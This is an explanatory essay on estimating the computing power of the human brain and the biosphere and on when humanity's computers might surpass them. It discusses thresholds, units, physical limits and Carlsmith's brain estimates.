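# Comparing humanity's computing power with the human brain and the biosphere as a sign of a technological turning point

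## What is compared with what

For almost thirty years, researchers in robotics, physics and ecology have compared the growth of computing with nature. They estimate how much information a natural system handles, whether one human brain or the whole living world, do the same for the computers that people have built, and work out when the machine total passes the natural one. They treat that date as a landmark in the history of technology or, in bolder versions of the idea, in the history of life. The natural quantity is the *threshold*, and the moment when the machine total exceeds it is the *crossing*.

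The roboticist Hans Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, estimated the speed and memory a machine would need to match the brain's general intellectual performance, and predicted that cheap machines would have both in the 2020s. The inventor Ray Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, predicted when $1,000 would buy the capacity of one human brain and, later, of the whole human race. He saw these as milestones on the way to what he calls the Singularity, technological change so fast that it breaks the continuity of human history. Hilbert and López (2011), in *The World's Technological Capacity to Store, Communicate, and Compute Information*, inventoried the world's information technology from 1986 to 2007. Hilbert's summary compares the totals with nerve impulses and DNA, mostly to give readers a feel for the numbers. Gillings, Hilbert and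 Kemp (2016), in *Information in the Biosphere*, went much further, claiming that digital information is bringing about an evolutionary transition comparable to the arrival of DNA or of language.

In Nautilus, the astrophysicist Gregory Laughlin compared the world's computing with the copying of DNA in living cells. He and several colleagues also asked how long the Earth's energy supply could keep up with the growth of computing, in a working paper that Centauri Dreams' *Cloud Computing at Astronomical Scales* (2021) summarises. The most recent comparison, by Lloyd and Reilly (2025) in *Natural Intelligence*, counts elementary chemical events in all living things. Lloyd and Reilly conclude that machines are still far behind, which runs against the conclusions of most of the other comparisons.

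### Four thresholds

These authors are not all making the same comparison. At least four are in circulation, and people often run them together.

The lowest threshold compares all the world's computers with one human brain. Hilbert and López estimate that the world's computers matched the nerve impulses of a single brain in 1999 and those of 64 people by 2007. Because this comparison combines all the world's computers, it doesn't show whether any particular machine comes near a brain.

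The threshold for all human brains together is much higher. Kurzweil multiplies the figure for one brain by a round 10 billion people, which raises it by ten *orders of magnitude*, or factors of ten. In his later book, at least, he puts the landmark beyond even this threshold. According to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, he dates the Singularity to the mid-2040s, when he expects each year's new computing capacity to be a billion times more powerful than all of today's human intelligence.

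The comparison also includes how much the biosphere, meaning all life on Earth, currently processes per second. Brains account for a small part of this. Laughlin's figure in Nautilus covers the copying of DNA as cells divide. Lloyd and Reilly count a range of molecular changes, including the making and breaking of chemical bonds and the absorption of light in photosynthesis. The two totals differ by a factor of more than 3,000, mainly because they cover different processes.

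The last threshold is the total number of operations that life has carried out since it began, whereas the others are rates, measured in operations per second. A rate cannot be compared with a total, so the machine side must also be a total, either of all the operations that computers have ever carried out or of those they would carry out over a stated period. Lloyd and Reilly estimate life's total by multiplying its present rate by about four billion years. By that estimate, machines that matched the biosphere's rate today and then stopped improving would need another four billion years to match that total.

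Even two rates are easy to confuse when their units of time differ. Laughlin's article in Nautilus puts the biosphere at 3 × 10^29 bit operations per *second* and the world's data centres at 3 × 10^29 per *year*. The article states both units correctly, but a reader who skims will conclude that machines had already caught up. A year has about 30 million seconds, so on these figures the data centres were behind by a factor of about 30 million.

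There is no agreed threshold, and the choice seems to depend on what each author wanted to know. Moravec wanted to know when a robot could think like a person, so he used the human brain for comparison. Laughlin's article is partly about how a distant observer might detect a civilisation, and the natural comparison for that purpose is a planet's whole biosphere. Both choices are reasonable, but a date for reaching one threshold can't be used as the date for reaching another.

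### Processing, storage and transmission

The word "information" has a second ambiguity. *How to Measure the World's Technological Capacity to Communicate, Store, and Compute* (Hilbert and López, 2012) distinguishes three things that technology does with information. Storage carries it through time, communication carries it through space, and computation transforms it according to instructions. The paper measures storage in bits (a bit is one yes-or-no choice, and eight make a byte), communication in bits per second, and computation in instructions per second.

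The boundaries between computation, storage and communication are a little blurred. Hilbert and López leave a computer's working memory out of storage because it holds information only to assist a calculation under way. They count books as storage but not as communication, because they had no statistics on how many are sent by post. These decisions hardly affect comparisons across many orders of magnitude, but confusing the three quantities affects them a great deal, because the quantities have grown at very different rates. Hilbert and López found that between 1986 and 2007, general-purpose computing grew by 58 percent a year, two-way telecommunication by 28 percent, storage by 23 percent and broadcasting by 6 percent.

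Machines can be past a threshold on one measure and short of it on another. In 2007, the world's computers executed as many instructions per second as 64 human brains could fire nerve impulses, but all the DNA in one adult's body could hold more information than all human-made storage devices combined. Gillings and colleagues expect digital technology to store about as much information as all the DNA on Earth in about 110 years if growth continues. That forecast cannot confirm or contradict one about how fast machines and living cells process information.

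### One machine, $1,000 of machine, or all machines

*Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, a preview of the book in which Moravec developed his estimate, rates each natural or artificial "thinker" by the smallest general-purpose computer that could mimic its behaviour, so it compares one machine with one brain. Kurzweil instead considers how much computing power $1,000 will buy. Hilbert and López add up the computing power of the whole world.

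The world's computers combined are far more powerful than a single machine, so their total passes any given threshold long before a single affordable machine does. The world's general-purpose computers of 2007 had more than 25,000 times the power of IBM's Watson, the supercomputer that played the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. Hilbert and López estimate that the world total passed the power of one human brain in 1999. Kurzweil expected $1,000 of computing to reach that level around 2023, even though his estimate of the brain's power was about a fifth of theirs. The two dates are almost 25 years apart but do not conflict, because Hilbert and López counted all the world's general-purpose computers, while Kurzweil considered only what $1,000 would buy.

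A world total also depends on which processors are counted and how idle capacity is treated. The figure of 64 brains leaves out the processors inside modems, cars and graphics cards, which made up about 97 percent of the world's computing capacity in 2007 by the later count of Hilbert and López. The same article illustrates idle capacity with four internet subscribers whose lines have a combined nominal capacity of 10 megabits per second but carry an average of 0.3. Either installed capacity or actual use is a valid measure, but a comparison with nature should use the same one for both sides. The 64-brain figure does this by comparing the most that the computers can execute with the most nerve impulses that the brains can fire.

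### From a unit to a date

Each of these comparisons requires choosing a unit, estimating both sides in that unit, working out when humanity's computing power overtakes the brain or the biosphere, and then judging what that means.

The usual unit of processing today is the *FLOP*, or floating-point operation. Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable artificial intelligence systems, by domain* (2025) defines it as a single arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on floating-point numbers (roughly, numbers with a decimal point that can shift). *FLOP/s* is the number of such operations per second. Many writers use "FLOPS" instead, in which the "S" stands for "second" and is not a plural, according to TechTarget's *What is floating-point operations per second (FLOPS)?* A person who multiplies two decimal numbers on paper in ten seconds works at 0.1 FLOP/s.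 The Frontier supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory delivers 1.1 × 10^18 FLOP/s. Older sources use MIPS, millions of instructions per second, which is a related but different measure. Brains and cells do not work in either unit, so every comparison needs a rule for converting their activity into operations.

Most of the uncertainty comes from that rule. Moravec rates the human brain at 10^14 instructions per second, while Kurzweil's figure of 2 × 10^16 calculations per second is 200 times as large. In a single paper, Lloyd and Reilly estimate a few trillion operations per second for one brain by counting only the information in trains of nerve impulses, and around 10^19 by counting the molecules that carry signals between neurons. With estimates this far apart, the realistic aim is to get the order of magnitude right for a unit stated in advance.

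It may seem hopeless to date anything from estimates this loose. It is less hopeless than it looks, because the machine side has grown exponentially. The *doubling time* is the time that a growing quantity takes to double. Growth of 58 percent a year, the rate that Hilbert and López found for general-purpose computing, means a doubling time of about 18 months. If an estimate of the threshold is too low by a factor *R*, then the true crossing comes later by

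delay = doubling time × log₂ *R*.

A tenfold increase takes about 3.3 doublings, or five years at 18 months each. At that rate, the 200-fold gap between Moravec's and Kurzweil's estimates shifts the date by between eleven and twelve years. Kurzweil defends his predictions by arguing that errors of whole orders of magnitude move them by relatively few years. Faster growth shortens the delay. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, finds that the AI computing capacity added each quarter is doubling every nine months. If the total stock grew at that pace, a tenfold increase would take only two and a half years.

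The argument has two weak points. First, a large enough error still matters, because an error of six orders of magnitude moves the crossing by thirty years at 18 months per doubling. Second, the formula assumes that growth continues until the crossing. This may be a modest assumption for the nearer thresholds, but reaching the biosphere's takes many more doublings, and each one needs chips and the power to run them.

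Physics sets a floor under the power. In 1961, as Centauri Dreams' *A Black Cloud of Computation* (2021) recounts, Rolf Landauer of IBM derived a lower limit on the energy that computation consumes. The *Landauer limit* is the least energy that erasing one bit must dissipate as heat:

*E* = *kT* ln 2,

where *k* is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin) and *T* is the absolute temperature. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, this comes to roughly 3 × 10^-21 joules. One watt of power could therefore pay for at most about 3.5 × 10^20 erasures per second. Authors often describe the limit loosely as the cost of any bit operation. Strictly, as Gillings and colleagues note, only deletion has to cost energy, and in theory a machine could record and process information for nothing. Ordinary computers erase bits constantly, though, so for them the loose version is a fair guide.

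Present machines are far from the Landauer limit. Laughlin's blog post *Bit operations* reports that supercomputers became about 1,000 times more energy-efficient over twenty years, and extrapolates that they would need roughly another fifty to reach the limit. At that pace, their efficiency would improve some thirty million times in fifty years. In these comparisons, the limit shows how much room for improvement remains. It also gives the minimum power needed for any proposed rate of erasures, which one can then check against the energy available on Earth.

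The fourth step, judging what a crossing means, does not follow from the other three, and the people who supplied the numbers disagree about it. Moravec held that the growth of computing power sets the pace at which intelligent machines arrive, so for him a date for the hardware is nearly a date for the machines themselves. Kurzweil called the hardware "necessary but not sufficient" because someone must also find the right way to organise it, which he called the software of intelligence.

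## Choosing what counts as one operation

Researchers convert the activity of a brain or a leaf into operations in one of three ways. They estimate how large a computer would have to be to do the same job, count physical events, or calculate the most operations that physics would allow.

### Jobs, events and physical limits

*Functional equivalence* means rating a natural system by the FLOP/s that a computer would need to do the same job. Moravec's brain estimate uses this method. *Probability and consequences of living inside a computer simulation* uses a similar range, 10^14 to 10^16 operations per second, to calculate how many human brains a computer of the far future could simulate. This method is useful because it measures computers and natural systems in the same unit and leaves out any chemistry that doesn't affect the job. It is the right method for estimating when a machine could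 do a person's work.

The method's weakness is that its result depends on which job is chosen. A person doing arithmetic on paper manages only 0.1 FLOP/s, while Moravec's estimate for everything the brain does is 10^14 instructions per second. For a forest or an ocean, it is hard to say what the job would be. The method also requires a guess about how efficient the program could be, since an inefficient one needs more computing for the same job.

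*Event counting* avoids that problem by counting how many physical events of a chosen kind occur in a system per second. The events might be nerve impulses, copied letters of DNA or broken chemical bonds. Biologists measure most of the inputs anyway, and the method works as well on a bacterium as on a person, so it suits comparisons between organisms and questions about how much energy a given process uses. But the result depends heavily on which event one picks.

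The last approach is to calculate a ceiling. Margolus and Levitin, in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*, asked how quickly any physical system can pass from one state to another that a measurement could reliably tell apart from it. They proved that the time needed is

*t* ≥ *h*/4*E*,

where *h* is Planck's constant (6.6 × 10^-34 joule-seconds) and *E* is the system's average energy above the lowest it can have.

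The proof is short. In quantum mechanics a state is a mixture of parts with definite energies *E*ₙ, and each part oscillates at a frequency proportional to its energy. If *p*ₙ is the weight of each part, the overlap between the state at the start and the state at time *t* is

*S* = Σ *p*ₙ exp(−2π*i* *E*ₙ*t*/*h*),

and the two states are fully distinct when *S* is zero. For every *x* ≥ 0, cos *x* ≥ 1 − (2/π)(*x* + sin *x*). Applying this to each term gives

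Re *S* ≥ 1 − 4*Et*/*h* + (2/π) Im *S*.

When *S* is zero its real and imaginary parts both vanish, which leaves 4*Et*/*h* ≥ 1, and that is the bound.

A system that alternates between two states can change state up to 4*E*/*h* times per second, where *E* is the energy the system contains and *h* is Planck's constant. A system that passes through a long series of different states, as a computer does, can reach only half that rate, 2*E*/*h*, which is about 3 × 10^33 operations per second for each joule. The Landauer limit, by contrast, concerns the energy a system gives off as heat.

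In *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, Lloyd applied the two-state version to a one-kilogram computer. Counting all the energy in its mass, he got 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second. Splitting the energy among more logic gates doesn't change the total, because each gate then runs proportionately slower. Lloyd says real laptops fall far short because nearly all their energy is in the mass of their particles, where it performs no logic operations, and because they use billions of electrons to store a single bit. Living things mostly fall far short too. According to *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers* (2025), photosynthesis is an exception, because light absorption and the movement of the captured energy can reach the limit.

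The bound is the same for a kilogram of brain and a kilogram of gravel, so it can rule out impossible computing speeds but is of little use for describing a particular system. It may not even be a true limit on computing. In *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy*, Jordan (2017) constructed theoretical systems whose computing speed grows without limit relative to their energy. He argues that a real limit also requires assumptions about how densely matter can hold information and how fast information can travel.

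Kurian (2025), in *Computational capacity of life in relation to the universe*, shows that a ceiling can be far higher than an ordinary count. He rates a neuron at about 10^3 operations per second by its electrical spikes, but a bundle of protein fibres inside the neuron at up to about 10^13. The second figure comes from how fast the fibres' excited states decay after they absorb ultraviolet light, and is within a factor of 100 of the Margolus-Levitin bound for light of that energy. But the experiments behind it measured fluorescence, and fast fluorescence isn't evidence that the cell uses these decays to compute.

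A tighter ceiling comes from power. Scharf and Witkowski (2023), in *Rebuilding the Habitable Zone From the Bottom Up with Computational Zones*, cap the rate of any biological operation at

rate ≤ ε*P* / (α*kT* ln 2),

where *P* is the power flowing through the system, ε is the share of it that reaches the process, and α is the cost of one operation as a multiple of the Landauer limit. A human body runs on about 100 watts. Setting ε and α to 1, which is as generous as possible, gives about 3 × 10^22 bit erasures per second at body temperature.

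### Which events count

Among those who count events, the main disagreement is about which ones are computation at all.

Kempes, Wolpert and colleagues (2017), in *The thermodynamic efficiency of computations made in cells*, use a strict test. A biological process counts as an operation if it is reliable and repeatable, and especially if one can clearly model it as digital. Their main example is translation, in which a ribosome (the cell's machine for building proteins) reads a strand of RNA and joins amino acids in the order the strand specifies. There are 20 kinds of amino acid, and the same strand reliably gives the same protein.

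The minimum energy for an operation can be calculated only if its input and output are defined, as they are here. By a generalised form of the Landauer limit, selecting one amino acid from 20 equally common kinds takes at least *kT* ln 20, or 1.24 × 10^-20 joules. The cell uses four molecules of ATP, the small molecule that carries energy inside cells. That comes to 3.17 × 10^-19 joules, about 26 times the minimum.

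Kempes and colleagues count only translation and the copying of DNA, which leaves out most of what a cell does. They describe biological computation as nested, with ribosomes inside cells, networks of chemical reactions built from what the ribosomes make, signals between cells, and eventually animals in societies. They keep their totals deliberately low because counting the bit operations in even one metabolic network is very difficult.

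Scharf and Witkowski also focus on the lowest level, but they decide what counts as computation by its purpose. They tie computation to *semantic information*, which is information about the environment that helps a living thing persist. Copying DNA qualifies, and so might gene regulation or the breakdown of used RNA. In their view, making ATP arguably does not, because ATP supports computation without being informational itself. They accept that making or breaking a single bond can be part of a computation, as long as the change takes part in using or passing on information.

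Lloyd and Reilly use the term *bio-op* for any elementary molecular change with a biological function, such as the making of ATP. They reason that every molecule registers information in its composition and shape, so every reaction transforms information. They calculate the total by dividing the energy flowing through living things by the energy of a typical bond, so anything that raises a person's metabolic rate also raises the count. A person therefore performs more bio-ops running upstairs than sitting over a chess problem. That seems rather odd for a measure of information processing, though it would be fine for a measure of chemical activity.

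The strict definition also fails to distinguish useful operations from useless or harmful ones. Makarieva, Nefiodov and Li (2020), in *Life's Energy and Information*, point out that translation proceeds in the same way whether the protein helps the organism or belongs to a virus attacking it. They compare it to printing, which costs the same whatever is in the book. Kempes's test would count both proteins equally. FLOP/s has the same defect, since a chip can multiply random numbers as fast as useful ones. Semantic information is an attempt to deal with this, but nobody can calculate it from a metabolic rate, so it is much harder to count.

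### If everything computes

Lloyd and Reilly's reasoning about molecules applies equally to gravel, and they accept this, since in their view the whole universe computes. *Hempel's dilemma and the physics of computation* sets out the longer argument that Lloyd has made elsewhere. He argues that the universe is a computer because the states of its particles hold information and the laws of physics systematically turn each state into the next. On this account, the universe can have performed up to 10^120 operations so far. The general view that all physical processes are computations is called *pancomputationalism*. *Discussion on the Relationship between Computation, Information, Cognition, and Their Embodiment* defends a version in which an agent who observes physical change sees it as information processing.

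The objection to such a loose definition is that it leaves nothing to compare. If everything computes, we learn nothing about brains from the fact that they compute. The rate of computation is also just energy in different units, so machines would overtake the biosphere once they outweighed it.

Most of these authors respond by adding a condition on what counts as an operation. Lloyd and Reilly require a biological function, which excludes gravel, and Kempes and colleagues require a reliable digital operation, which excludes much more. Adding a condition restores the difference between a brain and a stone, but it doesn't determine the number of operations, because each condition gives a different count.

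Another reply is to be careful about what the number means. In a 2002 paper, *Computational capacity of the universe*, Lloyd allows three readings of his operation count: the most computing that the matter in a system could have done, the work a quantum computer would need to simulate the system, or the computing that the system itself has done. Only the last reading requires believing that the universe is a computer.

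The most important reply for comparisons with machines is that computation can occur at several levels. *The Multiple Paths to Multiple Life* notes that transistors, processors and networks of computers all compute. Nobody insists that only the transistors really compute and that the rest is a by-product. If that is right, no single level is the correct one for counting a brain's operations either. Researchers can count at whatever level suits the question, provided they count the machine's operations at a comparable level.

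### One brain, several numbers

Lloyd and Reilly's estimates for the brain depend greatly on the level at which they count operations. They start with about 10^11 neurons, each firing around 10 times a second, or about 10^12 spikes per second in total. When they count only the information in the spike trains, they get a few trillion operations per second, or a few per spike.

Each neuron has on the order of 10^3 synapses, the junctions where it passes signals to other neurons. Counting synapse firings instead of spikes therefore gives 10^15 per second. In a note, Lloyd and Reilly give a range of 10^15 to 10^18 for counts of neuron or synapse firings. Their inputs yield only the low end, and they don't explain the high end, which would require a thousand times as many synapses or much more frequent firing.

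When a synapse fires, it releases on the order of 10^4 molecules of neurotransmitter, the chemical that carries the signal across. Counting each molecule that binds to a receptor gives 10^19 operations per second. Lloyd and Reilly prefer this figure because a binding event is the closest thing in the nervous system to a bio-op elsewhere in the body. Changing only what counts as an operation has raised the estimate for the brain by a factor of several million.

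They put the whole body at 10^20 to 10^22 bio-ops per second, and conclude that the brain's signalling accounts for at most a few percent of the total. The body figure looks too high on their own assumptions, which are that perhaps 1 to 10 percent of the body's 100 watts goes directly into bio-ops, at 0.1 to 1 electronvolt each (an electronvolt is 1.6 × 10^-19 joules). Those assumptions give a range from 6 × 10^18 bio-ops per second (1 watt at 1 electronvolt each) to 6 × 10^20 (10 watts at 0.1 electronvolts each). This overlaps only the bottom of the stated range, and getting near the top takes the full 100 watts. With the lower figures, the brain's 10^19 bio-ops per second could be anything from almost 2 percent of the body's total to more than the whole total. The difference matters little in a comparison spanning thirty orders of magnitude, but it undermines the claim that thinking is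 a minor part of the body's information processing.

### The same rule applied to a chip

If we count every molecule that binds to a receptor in a brain as an operation, we should also count every transistor that switches in a chip. Nvidia says its H100, for example, a processor that AI companies use widely, has 80 billion transistors. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, report a clock rate of 1.83 billion cycles per second and a peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s in the 16-bit format common in AI.

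Not every transistor switches on every cycle. Ho and colleagues say that the active share is typically around 10 percent in practical devices, and the calculation here assumes that this holds for the H100:

8 × 10^10 transistors × 1.83 × 10^9 cycles per second × 0.1 ≈ 1.5 × 10^19 switchings per second.

Dividing by the peak rate gives roughly 15,000 switchings for each FLOP.

Energy use gives a rough check on the assumption that 10 percent of transistors are active. The lowest energy that Ho and colleagues list for switching a logic gate is 10^-16 joules. If each transistor switching used that much, the chip would need about 1,500 watts, nearly three times the roughly 500 watts they take as its design power. So 10 percent is probably somewhat high, although a gate contains several transistors and each may use less energy. The count also depends on which transistors are included. Ho and colleagues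 suggest that perhaps only a third of the circuitry serves 16-bit arithmetic, which would cut the ratio to about 5,000 switchings per FLOP. A 16-bit multiplier alone might take about 4,800 transistors, and with a tenth of them active, each multiplication would involve only about 500 switchings. Counting just those would be like leaving ATP out of the biological count. Under any of these choices, one FLOP involves hundreds or thousands of switchings.

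The table sets the chip beside Lloyd and Reilly's brain, with a coarse and a fine count for each.

| | H100, 10^15 FLOP/s | H100, 1.5 × 10^19 switchings per second |
|---|---|---|
| **Brain, 10^15 synapse firings per second** | about equal | chip ahead 15,000 times |
| **Brain, 10^19 neurotransmitter bindings per second** | brain ahead 10,000 times | about equal |

The near-ties are partly luck. A synapse happens to release about as many molecules per firing as an H100 switches transistors per FLOP, but there is no reason to think that a synapse firing does the same work as a multiplication. The other two table cells are more worrying, because the apparent lead in each comes entirely from counting fine events on one side and coarse events on the other. By the earlier delay formula, a 15,000-fold mismatch would move a crossing by about 21 years if computing doubles every 18 months.

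Lloyd and Reilly define a logical operation in a computer as a transistor switching from one state to another, but their tally for the world's machines allows each processor only 10^10 to 10^11 operations per second. An H100 does more than a hundred million times that many switchings. Most of the world's processors are much smaller, so the total has to be checked another way, which Lloyd and Reilly's energy figures make possible. They put the power consumption of all computers at about 10^11 watts and the output at 10^10 operations per joule, so each operation uses 10^-10 joules. Ho and colleagues put the energy needed to switch a gate between 10^-16 and 10^-13 joules. The energy used by each operation in the tally could therefore switch a gate between a thousand and a million times.

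If all the power went into switching, the machine total would rise from about 10^21 to between 10^24 and 10^27 operations per second. The true figure must be lower because wires and memory use much of the power, but it is probably still too high for Lloyd and Reilly's claim that one human body processes about as much as all the world's computers to hold. Their conclusion about life as a whole is safer, because their estimate for the biosphere, 10^33 to 10^35 bio-ops per second, is at least a million times the highest of these machine totals.

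## Estimating one human brain and all human brains

Most estimates of the brain in FLOP/s rest on functional equivalence, because we can say roughly what a brain does, which is harder for a forest. The most thorough estimate was made for Open Philanthropy, a funder now called Coefficient Giving, which wanted to know when AI systems might be able to do what people do. For that purpose, Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, tried to work out how many FLOP/s would be enough to match a brain at any mental task. Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods: modelling the brain's mechanisms, scaling up from a part that engineers can already imitate, dividing the brain's energy supply by the Landauer limit, and measuring the communication between neurons.

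He was looking for a number that is big enough, not necessarily the smallest one. He compares this to someone who wants to build a brick bridge but has only an old steel one to study. They might work out that 100,000 bricks would be enough without knowing whether 50,000 would be too.

### Counting spikes at synapses

The most common method multiplies three numbers:

FLOP/s = synapses × spikes reaching each synapse per second × FLOP per spike.

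The brain has roughly 10^11 neurons, and most estimates give each one between 1,000 and 10,000 synapses, so the total is 10^14 to 10^15.

The firing rate is harder to estimate. Neurons can fire more than 100 times a second, but recordings from living animals mostly give averages between 0.01 and 10, and those recordings may favour the most active cells. Carlsmith gives most weight to an argument from energy. Each spike uses energy, and in 2003 the neuroscientist Peter Lennie calculated that the energy available to the cortex can sustain an average of only about 0.16 spikes per second per neuron. An average of 1.8 would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. Carlsmith settles on 0.1 to 1 spikes per second. Lloyd and Reilly's 2025 count of synapse firings assumes 10 per second, which by Lennie's calculation would need far more energy than the brain has available.

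The simplest estimate is one FLOP for each spike that arrives at a synapse. The spike raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage by an amount that depends on the synapse's strength, and a computer can imitate this by adding one number to a running total. The number need not be precise. According to one study that Carlsmith cites, a synapse's strength holds at least 4.7 bits of information, and he guesses that 8-bit arithmetic would be adequate. His high estimate is 100 FLOP. This covers the 40 FLOP that the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar proposed for modeling how a synapse's effect changes over about 20 milliseconds, and leaves some margin for whatever else the simple model misses.

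The table shows how much the firing rate matters. Each cell gives FLOP/s for 10^14 and for 10^15 synapses.

| Average spikes per synapse per second | 1 FLOP per spike | 100 FLOP per spike |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10^13 to 10^14 | 10^15 to 10^16 |
| 1 | 10^14 to 10^15 | 10^16 to 10^17 |
| 10 | 10^15 to 10^16 | 10^17 to 10^18 |

The top two rows give Carlsmith's range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. Kurzweil gets 2 × 10^16 from a similar multiplication, with 10^14 connections each making 200 calculations per second. At one calculation per second, his inputs would give 10^14, which is Moravec's estimate. The 200-fold gap between their estimates is therefore no larger than the disagreement about how many calculations each connection makes per second.

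One defense of a number like 200 is that a computer might have to update every synapse at regular intervals, whether or not a spike arrives. A simulation that did so every millisecond would need 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s even at one FLOP per update. Carlsmith assumes that a well-designed machine could skip the idle synapses, and he admits that his estimate depends heavily on this assumption.

### Are neurons more complicated than that?

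The multiplication above leaves out the computation that determines whether each neuron fires. There are at least a thousand times fewer neurons than synapses, but most models compute whether each neuron fires at every time step, often a thousand times a second or more. A synapse, on Carlsmith's figures, receives at most one spike a second, so the two effects roughly cancel. For 10^11 neurons, updating the simplest unit used in artificial neural networks every 10 milliseconds takes 10^13 FLOP/s. A more lifelike model by Eugene Izhikevich takes 13 FLOP per millisecond for each neuron, or about 10^15 FLOP/s for the brain. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, a classic set of equations for the currents that flow through a neuron's membrane, takes 120 FLOP per tenth of a millisecond, or about 10^17 FLOP/s for the brain. Carlsmith thinks the Hodgkin-Huxley model is already more detailed than necessary.

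The main challenge to that view comes from dendrites, the branches on which a neuron receives its inputs. Dendrites can combine inputs in complicated ways and even produce spikes of their own, rather than just passing signals to the cell body as the simple picture assumes. In 2020 Beniaguev and colleagues trained an artificial network to predict the output of a detailed simulation of one cortical neuron. They needed a network with seven layers, which by Carlsmith's calculation requires about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s. For 10^11 neurons, that comes to 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s, or 20,000 times the top of his range. When they removed the effect of one type of receptor from the simulation, a network with a single hidden layer was enough, so that receptor seems to cause most of the difficulty.

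Carlsmith gives several reasons not to rely on this result. Beniaguev and colleagues thought a smaller network would probably be enough. They were also predicting the neuron's voltage and the timing of its individual spikes very closely, and nobody knows whether the brain depends on such detail. Finally, something can take a lot of computation to predict without being a powerful computer. A hurricane, for example, takes a supercomputer to predict but couldn't be used to run a supercomputer's programs. Beniaguev and colleagues proposed a test that would avoid this last objection: teach a real neuron a task that the seven-layer network can learn, such as recognising handwritten digits. If the neuron learned it, that would be strong evidence against the simple models.

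There is also an argument that dendrites can't add very much. Dario Amodei, who was then advising Open Philanthropy, pointed out that they have the shape of a tree, so the number of places where branches combine signals cannot exceed the number of inputs. Take a neuron with 1,000 inputs, and allow one FLOP for each addition and ten for each more complicated (nonlinear) step. Without dendrites, it needs 1,000 + 10 = 1,010 FLOP. With ten branches that each process 100 inputs before passing on the result, it needs

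10 × (100 + 10) + 10 + 10 = 1,120 FLOP.

Even with as many branches as inputs, the required computation rises only about elevenfold. But both models in this comparison process every input at every time step. Compared with an estimate that counts computation only for spikes, a few hundred dendritic steps per millisecond could multiply the total by a hundred or more.

The brain also sends signals in other ways, including through chemicals that drift between cells and activity in glia, the non-neuronal cells that make up about half of the brain. Carlsmith's best guess is that these would not add much to the computing power required. Most of these signals are slower or less precisely targeted than spikes, and one estimate is that a non-neuronal cell uses only 3 percent as much energy as a neuron.

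These are all reasons the estimate might be too low, but it could easily be too high. Suppose someone who didn't understand computers applied the same method to Nvidia's V100 chip, allowing one FLOP per transistor per clock tick. With 2 × 10^10 transistors and 10^9 ticks per second, they would get 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s. The chip actually delivers about 10^14, so the method overshoots by a factor of 200,000. The brain may also do much less computation than a count of its parts suggests. Recordings suggest that the activity of thousands of neighbouring neurons varies along only about ten independent dimensions, which would make sense if many unreliable cells were jointly representing a few quantities. Carlsmith says he would put this possibility at the top of his list for further work.

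### Scaling up from the retina

Moravec's method avoids most of these questions about mechanism. The retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, does a job that robot vision programs can also do. About a million fibres run from it to the brain, and Moravec treats each one as reporting an edge or a movement in its own patch of the image, about ten times a second. His programs needed around 100 instructions for one such detection:

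10^6 fibres × 100 instructions × 10 per second = 10^9 instructions per second.

The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina, so he multiplies by 10^5 and gets 10^14.

The scaling factor is easy to dispute. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, a recollection of how his forecasts changed, Moravec says he first scaled up by the number of neurons and got only 10^13. He later preferred mass and volume, arguing that the retina's neurons are unusually small and tightly packed. Anders Sandberg, a researcher on brain emulation, objected that the retina and the brain are built too differently for volume to mean much, and preferred to count neurons. Carlsmith lists possible factors from about 1,000 (the low end for neurons) to a million (the high end for synapses), which would put Moravec's answer anywhere from 10^12 to 10^15. Moravec and Sarpeshkar even disagree on the weight of a retina,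 with Moravec using 0.02 grams and Sarpeshkar 0.4.

The starting figure of 10^9 is also incomplete, because the retina does things that Moravec's programs did not have to do. It anticipates motion, adapts to changes in brightness and can signal that an expected flash failed to appear. Two more recent artificial networks predict the spikes that leave the retina, one for salamanders and one for primates. Carlsmith estimates that they need 10^7 and 10^8 FLOP/s per fibre, compared with Moravec's 1,000. Scaling these figures up to the whole brain gives 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s.

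He considers these numbers only weak evidence for a higher requirement, because nobody designed the networks to minimise computation and predicting exact spikes is harder than finding edges. The salamander network would use about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s to cover 2,500 fibres with an image of 50 by 50 pixels. A good image classifier processing ten much larger pictures a second needs about half that, and it recognises objects, which the retina doesn't.

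Image classifiers can also be compared with the visual cortex. A model built on one of them can account for about half of the explainable variation in the firing of neurons in a monkey's primary visual cortex. But it is very unclear how much of this area's work is classifying images. In mice, neurons in the same area also respond to the animal's own movements. Carlsmith concludes only that his range of 10^13 to 10^17 is probably not much too low.

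Kurzweil also estimated the whole brain's computing power by scaling up from models of its parts. He got 10^14 calculations per second from a model of how the brain locates sounds, and 10^15 from a simulation of 10,000 neurons in the cerebellum. The simulation needed 10^8 calculations per second. Both estimates are well below the one he based on synapses.

### Energy and communication as checks

The brain runs on about 20 watts. At body temperature the Landauer limit is 3 × 10^-21 joules per bit, so the brain can erase at most

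20 / (3 × 10^-21) ≈ 7 × 10^21 bits per second.

Sandberg published this bound as 1.6 × 10^22, but he used a limit of 1.3 × 10^-21 joules, less than half the value the formula gives at body temperature.

To turn erasures into FLOP/s, we must assume that a computer needs no more than one FLOP to reproduce each erasure. That seems generous, since one FLOP on an ordinary chip involves a great many bit operations. But if the brain did much of its work in steps that erase nothing, the bound would not cover them. Carlsmith thinks the true requirement is unlikely to exceed the bound, although he doesn't regard the argument as conclusive.

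In 1998 the neuroscientist Simon Laughlin (not the astrophysicist Gregory Laughlin) and his colleagues estimated that real nerve cells and synapses use 10^5 to 10^8 times the thermodynamic minimum energy for each bit. Dividing the ceiling by those factors gives 7 × 10^13 to 7 × 10^16 bits per second. The agreement with Carlsmith's range may be partly luck, because bits are not FLOP, but it still makes figures like 10^21 look less plausible.

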